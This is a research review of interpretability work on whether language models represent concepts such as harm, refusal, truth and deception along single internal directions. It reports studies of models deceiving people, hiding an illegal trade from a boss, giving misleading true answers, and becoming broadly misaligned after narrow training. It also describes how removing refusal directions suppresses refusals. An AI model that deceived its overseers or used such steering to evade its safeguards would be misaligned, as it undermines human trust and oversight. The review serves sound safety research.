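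The formula shows how a hidden concept can make a known one less useful for prediction. Suppose someone judges from size alone whether a house costs more than average. Each extra unit of size adds 3 to the price, but larger houses tend to be in cheaper places, which takes off 2, so size seems to add only 1. If size has a variance of 1 and N is also 1, the limit on accuracy is 75 percent, compared with 90 percent if size and location were unrelated.

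In 600 simulated datasets that fit these assumptions, bottleneck models averaged 78.3 percent when the hidden concepts were unrelated to the known ones, 71.8 percent when they reinforced the known relationships and 69.9 percent when they clashed with them. Networks without a bottleneck reached about 94 percent in all three cases. Most of the loss therefore came from omitting the hidden concepts, and frustration added comparatively little.

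The weighted score was highest in the frustrated datasets, but it was small everywhere, averaging 0.037 in those datasets and 0.016 when the hidden concepts were unrelated. The assumptions may explain why the scores were small. In these datasets, the best possible predictor responds to the same weighted sum of activations for every input, so g always points the same way. Every weighted similarity is then +1 or −1, the product for any triple is +1, and no triple can be frustrated. The positive scores must therefore come from differences between the trained networks and the best predictor. The method needs a task in which different things matter for different inputs, but its theory covers only a simpler case.

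If the linear assumptions fail, the method can also miss relationships. Discomfort is high when a room is very cold or very hot, so its covariance with temperature can be zero even though discomfort depends on temperature. A concept that the network represents as a circle, such as the day of the week, has no single direction to compare.

### Sarcastic headlines and seabirds

Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on two real tasks, in each of which two known concepts and an omitted one form a frustrated triple. The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using their activations in a language model. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to move in opposite directions, and the omitted one was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The second task was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 photographs, where the known concepts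 were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the omitted one was a solid wing pattern.

The researchers trained one bottleneck model without the omitted concept and one with it, and compared the frustration scores of the two known concepts.

| Task | Frustration score, concept omitted | Frustration score, concept included | Accuracy, concept omitted | Accuracy, concept included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
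| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The weighted score fell in both tasks (p = 0.049 each), while the unweighted one did not change significantly. The gains in accuracy were large but not statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). Each comparison uses ten runs that shared most of their training data, so even the p-values of 0.049 are probably too low. In the sarcasm task, the typical difference between paired runs was only 0.003, so a few runs produced most of the difference in the table.

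The researchers knew the missing concept in advance and picked it because it formed a frustrated triple. The experiments therefore show that adding the right concept can lower the score, but not that the score can lead anyone to a concept they hadn't thought of. They also lack a control in which the researchers added an irrelevant concept. To find an unknown concept, a researcher would have to inspect the autoencoder direction that clashed most with the known concepts and work out what it means, and a different autoencoder might give a different direction.

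### The model's own list depends on how researchers extract it

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these directions could serve as a definitive list, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (none of its items could be broken down into simpler ones). They compared eight autoencoders whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions, all for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also compared two for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

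Researchers tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete by inserting directions from a larger one and checking whether the smaller autoencoder then rebuilt the activations more accurately, which it often did. For example, 657 of the directions in the dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

A larger dictionary can also split or combine the concepts in a smaller one. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six directions can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one direction for each combination and so need only one. Training favours the second description because it penalises using many directions at once, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

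Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a large dictionary of directions that a first autoencoder had learned from GPT-2. It broke a direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variation in the dictionary's directions, so the breakdown was incomplete. Still, whether "Einstein" counts as one concept or several seems to depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The study covered only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

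The concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its design as well as its size. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each common design works best for concepts arranged in a particular way. In two of them, ReLU and JumpReLU, a dictionary item is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large numbers as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. An item could pick out "large" or "medium and large", but no flat boundary separates "medium" from both of the others. Another design, TopK, uses the same number of directions for every input, so it works poorly when some concepts are simple and others need several dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder that allowed for both problems, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

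Methods can report different concepts even when they have found the same thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. If a network represents the weekdays as a single circle, the first kind might report a few directions that span the circle and the second a set of points along it.

### When a concept is the model's own

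Researchers have more reason to attribute a concept to the model if it still appears when they change the method. A direction that appears in only one dictionary may be a product of that dictionary's size or random starting point. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods make different assumptions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders both use flat boundaries to detect concepts, so they could distort a concept in the same way. Agreement between either of them and a TopK autoencoder would be better evidence.

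To show that a network uses a concept, one has to steer along the concept's direction and find that behaviour changes as expected for that concept, and more than it does under steering in random directions. Neither recurrence nor a successful probe is enough. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoder directions lacked the expected causal effects.

Changing activations can also help show how finely to divide a concept. If a network uses "blue" as a unit, replacing it with "red" should have the same effect on how the network treats squares, circles and triangles. If it uses "blue square" as a unit, changing that direction should affect blue squares but not blue circles. A network could also use "blue" for one task and "blue square" for another, in which case it would have both concepts and neither dictionary would be wrong.

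## Does a model represent harm as one thing?

As with "blue square", a researcher who finds "harm" in a network may have found one unit or a blend of several. People call a request to a chatbot harmful for at least five reasons. The topic may be dangerous, the person asking may have bad intentions, the result may hurt someone, the developer's policy may forbid an answer, or the model may simply refuse. Ordinary requests can meet some of these criteria and not others, whether or not the model refuses.

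| Request | Dangerous topic? | Bad intentions? | Could hurt someone? | Against policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a wartime gas injured soldiers | Yes | No | No | No |
| A stalker asks where a former partner now lives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A parent asks for a home remedy to avoid seeing a doctor | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A customer asks an airline's chatbot about a rival's fares | No | No | No | Yes |

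Many studies instead compare blatantly harmful requests with everyday ones. The two groups differ in all five ways, so a direction that separates them could represent any of the five.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made this kind of comparison in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that controlled refusal (see the first section). When they added this direction during harmless requests, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The reply might mean that the direction represents danger, or only that a model that has begun to refuse goes on to produce a typical reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead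 of refusal.

They call the direction both necessary and sufficient, but "single" can mean three things. A direction is *sufficient* if pushing activations along it produces the behaviour. It is *necessary* if removing it stops the behaviour. It *covers every case* if scores along it sort all requests correctly, whatever the kind of harm or the language.

Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is greater than 1, where x measures danger and y measures how far a request exceeds the model's abilities. A request for a weapon scores (1.5, 0), and a request to phone the user's mother scores (0, 1.5). Raising x far enough makes the model refuse any request, so x is sufficient for refusal. Setting x to zero makes the model accept the weapon request but not the phone request, which already scores zero on x, so x is necessary only for refusals about danger. The y direction is also sufficient, though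 it is perpendicular to x.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found a similar pattern in three open models. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

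Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals by about the same amount, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. A direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together had a broader effect, so which refusals a "single" direction affects depends partly on the examples used to compute it.

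Even refusals of harmful requests alone don't depend on a unique direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for directions b₁, b₂ and so on such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with each λ at least 0,

also controls refusal. Such a region is called a cone, and every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. A cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so finding one that is sufficient says little about how many there are.

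Perpendicular directions may still interact, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another that was perpendicular to it. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other this way, and found several. Removing any one of them reduced refusals more than removing a random direction did, and in one model removing several had a larger effect. Independent directions can each matter if refusal depends on all of them, as a car needs both fuel and a battery. But the researchers found these directions by optimising for an effect on refusal, using the same target answers each time, so the results are better evidence of which directions can control refusal than of which ones the model normally uses.

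### Recognising harm without refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds to study activations in three open models, at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the fixed markers that follow it. At the end of the instruction, the activations mostly clustered by whether the request was harmful, and after the markers they mostly clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

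Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so that judging a prompt harmful required an agreeable answer. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless prompts from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the refusal direction has more to do with declining than with judging harm.

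In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated this kind of test with mixed results. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33 percent of one Qwen model's answers. It reversed 23 percent of a Llama model's answers, but none in a stricter version of the test that used a random direction as a control.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score to classify the requests that each model had handled wrongly. Random sorting would put half in each group.

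| Model | Harmful requests it answered that scored as harmful | Harmless requests it refused that scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

Nearly every harmful request that Llama 2 answered had registered as harmful. The results for the other two models are less clear, because more than 40 percent of such requests did not register as harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff may have been wrong for those models. The models may also draw the boundary of harm differently from the people who labelled the requests. The requests come from a test set called SORRY-Bench, which includes requests for professional advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give, and a model could reasonably treat many of those as harmless.

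Later studies found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in some layers across five families of models. *SafeDepth* (2026) examined models that skip some layers to save computation. By layer 16, a probe could score a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95 percent of the time. But of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. Skipping a later layer could also turn a refusal into an answer.

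Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, studied a model's parameters instead of its activations. They looked for parameters that matter for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers even when the model could not refuse. The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining and detecting harm depended on largely different parameters.

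Orgad and colleagues claim that these parameters are necessary but not that they are sufficient, since a model with no others would not work at all. The change also made models refuse more harmless requests, including some for financial advice, so it did not isolate harm perfectly.

### Dangerous, wrong, painful or forbidden

A signal for harmfulness that is separate from refusal could still stand for any of the other four properties. The strongest evidence is for a distinction between dangerous topics and harmful requests. In the table above, most of the harmless requests that models wrongly refused scored as harmless, even though such requests often resemble dangerous ones. Models also seem to have signals for dangerous topics. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Yeo and others in which sparse autoencoder features for harm often responded to dangerous words in the prompt.

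Whether a request is harmful also differs from whether it is morally wrong. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two in the model OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of similar requests that led the model to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to its partner shifted how strongly the model tended to disapprove and to refuse. Copying only the part of the activations along 16 moral directions reproduced 66 percent of the shift in disapproval, but only 24 percent of the shift in refusal. A single harm direction, which lay mostly outside the moral ones, reproduced 33 percent of the shift in refusal. OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse mainly because of something like harm, rather than because it judges the request wrong.

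The result is tentative, because the margin of error for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. It also didn't hold in Llama 3.1, where the moral directions reproduced 85 percent of the shift in refusal and 79 percent of the shift in judgement. Llama's refusals therefore appear to draw on moral content much more broadly than OLMo-3's. When requests varied in how bad the user's intentions were, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of the worst ones, whereas Llama refused nine in ten in a similar test.

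OLMo-3's training suggests why a model's moral and refusal directions might differ. Its moral directions formed while it was learning to predict text and survived later training, changing orientation once. Its refusal direction bore little resemblance to anything in the earlier model (cosine similarity 0.155). The model may have learned moral distinctions from human writing, and refusal from developers' later instructions about what to decline.

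A direction with a name like "pain" may not track whether someone gets hurt either. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied such a direction in 25 language models. Sentences about pain scored +0.84 on average in the first person but −0.07 in the third person, so the direction seems to concern the speaker's pain more than pain in general. Scenarios about a user's physical pain scored lowest of 21 categories. A direction built from lists of word meanings, without a language model, also put that category near the bottom, so the ranking could come from vocabulary. But that direction mostly lacked the drop from first to third person, which suggests the models do treat the two differently.

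Policy is the hardest of the five to assess. Joad and colleagues found that refusals on grounds of safety, content policy and professional advice resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests. This could be because they share a concept of what is forbidden, or because most forbidden requests are also harmful. A better test would change the policy while keeping the request the same. For example, if an airline's chatbot were instructed not to discuss a rival's fares, a question about those fares should activate a direction for policy but not one for harm.

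### Different harms, different languages

Even harmfulness in the narrow sense might be several concepts. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. A few independent directions accounted for most of the differences between the 55 probe directions. Steering along the main one nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness. One direction can therefore be enough to control harmful output even though the model distinguishes between kinds of harm.

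Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. This fits with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal directions vary, because their study included refusals unrelated to risk. Orgad and colleagues found that different kinds of harm share some parameters. Zeroing those that mattered for writing malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

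A direction computed from averages can make separate concepts look like one. If requests about weapons have activations (2, 0), requests about fraud (0, 2) and harmless requests (0, 0), the average difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 1). That direction separates both kinds of harm from harmless requests, even if the network handles weapons and fraud with entirely different components. Changing how the network represents weapons and checking whether its handling of fraud also changes, as with "blue" and "blue square", would show whether the two are separate.

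The answer also depends on the layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) studied one kind of harm in four models. Directions from early layers resembled one another, as did directions from late layers, but the two groups were nearly perpendicular to each other.

Comparing languages provides a further test, because translating a request doesn't make it less harmful. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with the most training data, 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in languages with the least. Yet a harmfulness score separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the 23 languages. The scores shifted between languages, which may explain the difference in refusals. Suppose harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2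 in English, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the scores in Tajik are 4 and 1, they separate the two kinds of request just as reliably, but the model answers both.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions were nearly the same across languages in which models had received safety training, but that the separation between harmful and harmless requests was weak or inconsistent in many non-English languages. The later explanation may therefore not apply everywhere. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested three languages with little training data. The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions matched it only at different layers. The study suggests that a direction transfers better the more safety training covers its language.

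### Narrow training, general misbehaviour

The best evidence for a broad representation of harm comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may become harmful in conversations unrelated to medicine. This would be hard to explain if the model represented each kind of bad behaviour separately. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found similar directions for misalignment in models trained independently, and could influence the models' behaviour by steering along them.

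*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether this shared structure is necessary. When researchers blocked a small set of directions throughout the narrow training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. These directions overlapped with the one for the model's usual assistant character, so blocking them might have disrupted that character instead. But the result was the same after the researchers excluded the overlap.

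The shared structure may represent a type of character more than harm itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the features examined, it steered the model towards misalignment most effectively. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found several such features in four open models, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The web documents most closely linked to these features were often stories about villains and domination. Steering along one feature made a model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or brought a misaligned model back to nearly normal. More than one feature was sufficient on its own, so the shared structure is not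 a single feature.

A model can also help with a harmful request without playing a villain. Orgad and colleagues found parameters that contributed to emergent misalignment. Zeroing the parameters identified from one kind of narrow training often protected against emergent misalignment from another kind, but zeroing the parameters for harmful answers did not reduce it. The models therefore seem to have at least two mechanisms, one for writing harmful answers and one for behaving badly in general, and each covers several subjects.

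Other evidence suggests that the shared structure is less stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was brittle and that activations drifted back and forth whether a model was becoming more or less aligned. It also found that some of the apparent change might come from the training data and the way researchers scored answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training prompts and on test prompts, but the misbehaviour varied from question to question.

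Researchers can also look for a bad character directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes "persona vectors", averaged steering directions computed from a written description of a trait and used to monitor or suppress it. Given a description of "evil", this method would return one direction whether the model had one concept of evil or separate ones for cruelty, greed and contempt. If the model has one concept, steering it along a direction computed only from examples of cruelty should also make it greedier and more contemptuous.

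## Do lying and deception correspond to a single signal inside a model?

A single internal signal for deception would let developers catch deceptive answers that look honest from the outside. But it would have to cover every case that matters, and the "single" directions for refusal don't do that for refusals. Covering every case of deception would be hard because people use the word for behaviours that have little in common.

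Suppose a chatbot is selling a house that has termites. It makes a *false statement* if it gives the wrong year of construction because of a typo in the listing. It makes a *statement it believes to be false* if a buyer asks for a silly sentence about the house and it replies that the roof is made of cheese. It shows an *intent to mislead* if it truthfully tells the buyer that an inspector looked for termites last month, so that the buyer will assume he found none. It deceives by *omission* if it lists the house's faults but leaves out the termites to get the sale. It engages in *role play* if a novelist asks for a scene with a dishonest estate agent and it writes the line "There are no termites here." A detector of false statements would miss the remark about the inspector and the omission, and might flag the novelist's scene.

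Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical test, under which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the model does. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Most early work looked for a simpler signal that indicates whether a statement is true.

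### Truth as a direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" to three sizes of Llama 2 and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly along a line. Probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on statements translating Spanish words, a nearly unrelated topic.

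These probes tracked more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model predicts "France", which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of statements like these.

Marks and Tegmark also steered the models. They gave a model a false translation, shifted its activations along the truth direction, and measured how strongly it then labelled the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones. In the middle-sized model, the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they used it to make true statements look false. The direction from a standard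 linear probe trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, though the probe classified statements about as accurately. A direction can therefore be good for detecting truth without being the one that most affects the model's answers.

Early truth probes did poorly on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements, a topic absent from their training data, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 percent.

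A score well below 50 percent suggests the probe was responding to something that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an example. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, account for the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activations for a statement as

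a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not".

Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1.5) and μ is zero. True plain statements then lie at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5), so a probe trained on them would learn the direction (1, 1.5).

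| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 1.5) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Plain, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second activation averages out and the probe learns (1, 0), which gets all four right.

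The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the middle-sized model. Plain statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so they are roughly opposite when t_P is much larger than t_G, perpendicular when the two are equally large, and roughly aligned when t_G is much larger. In the model, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark think the model may first compute something like close association and later a more abstract notion of truth.

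The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. A classifier built on the direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations.

Bürger and colleagues then tested the classifier on lies. They gave Llama 3 8B 26 scenarios with and without a reason to lie, including one about an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites. The classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, correctly classified 93.8 percent of the clear answers, compared with 79 percent for a standard probe. Only 104 of the 208 responses counted as clear answers; the researchers excluded the rest as ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. All the lies came from role play, in which the model's only information about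 the termites came from the prompt. The researchers also say they have shown only that truth takes up *at least* two dimensions.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a signal for truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. If large models acquire the signal in the same way, it may partly indicate how reliable a whole text is, as well as whether one sentence in it is true.

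### Searching for beliefs without labels

A truth probe is trained on statements that people have labelled, so it can't easily show what a model believes when people are wrong or don't know the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's beliefs without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that has the logical consistency we expect of truth.

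It starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes one version that ends with "Yes" and another that ends with "No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from one and of all the "No" versions from the other, so that the direction can't simply track which word came last. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is correct, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

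[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. Without the second term, the probe could output 0.5 for everything with a loss of 0. The second term raises that loss to 0.25.

The method divides the answers into two groups but does not show which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labeling of the groups was more accurate. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with questions that had wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 82 percent.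 This was early evidence that researchers could read an answer from a model's activations even when the model gave a different one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that nothing in the formula favours truth over other properties. Any property of a question would do, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms vanish. The method finds whichever of these perfect solutions matches the most prominent property in the activations.

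They tested this on film reviews that the method had to sort into positive and negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, and many runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. It also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so her opinion helped predict the next words. The method then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review.

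Farquhar and colleagues also tried describing Alice's general views without giving her opinion of each text. Nearly half the runs still learned her opinion on the topic those views concerned. The runs differed only in their random starting points, and a researcher without labels would have had no way to choose among them. A search of this kind could also pick up what a model expects its human reader to believe.

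### When a true statement misleads

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Bronston v. United States*, a US perjury case, a lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether language models can mislead without lying and whether truth probes would detect it. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and a reply that was misleading but not false. One question asks which industry the chip company Broadcom works in, and the misleading reply is that it originally made LEDs. When told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply 50 times, and 74 times after seeing two examples. With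 the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B went from 34 to 67, while Mistral 7B never did significantly better than chance.

Berger then trained truth probes on about 3,700 labelled statements and applied them to all three kinds of reply, both with and without the preceding question. The table gives the share of replies that the probes classified as false.

| Model and format | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
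|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reply alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, after the question | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, reply alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, after the question | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, reply alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, after the question | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

In most cases, the probes caught lies more often than misleading replies, and the gap was smaller when the probes could see the question. Rows are hard to compare with each other because the false alarm rate also differs between them, and a stricter cutoff would lower every figure in a row. A useful comparison of two detectors therefore measures how much deception each one catches at the same false alarm rate.

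Even the lower false alarm rates would be a problem in practice. If 10 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers were lies, a probe with the Llama rates from the second row would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 720 honest answers.

The results also don't show what the probes detected. Berger ran prepared replies through the model, so the model had not decided to deceive anyone. A sentence like "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" isn't deceptive by itself, and the model's activations could not show an intention behind it. The improvement when the question was included may mean that the probes learned to detect wrong or missing answers. If so, they would also flag someone who innocently changed the subject, a case Berger's replies did not include.

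### What counts as an example of deception?

To train or test a probe for deception itself, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues argue that the existing examples aren't yet good enough, for three reasons.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a habit from an attempt to change someone's beliefs, researchers have to change the situation, for example what the listener already knows, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

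Role play causes a different problem in examples from MASK, a commonly used set of prompts for measuring honesty. In one prompt, the model is a guard at a secret facility who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described the guard's posture and expression between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. When asked who had probably written such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. These responses suggest that Gemini didn't think the President was real, which makes it hard to call its false answer deception.

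The same doubt applies to a widely used scenario in which a model plays a trading bot, makes an illegal trade on inside information, and hides the reason from its boss. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes earlier work in which Goldowsky-Dill and others trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on scenarios like this one, which contain no instruction to lie. Success would show that a probe works without such an instruction, but not that it works outside fiction.

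Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers therefore suspect that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie.

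Researchers could avoid some of this uncertainty by using only cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to deceive someone. But a probe trained on these cases might learn to detect written plans and miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan. Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that take actions, because an action can contradict the model's statements.

These problems make poor test results hard to interpret. If a probe trained on lies doesn't flag a role play, the probe may have failed, or the role play may not involve deception.

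### Several signals or surface cues?

If a probe detects one kind of deception but fails on another, even though the labels are correct, the model may use several separate signals for what people call deception. Alternatively, the probe may have learned some other feature, such as style, that happened to correlate with deception in its training examples.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found support for both explanations in models of four sizes. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles reached about 0.98, even on styles not seen in training. The first probes had therefore relied partly on style, although the models also contained a signal that worked across styles.

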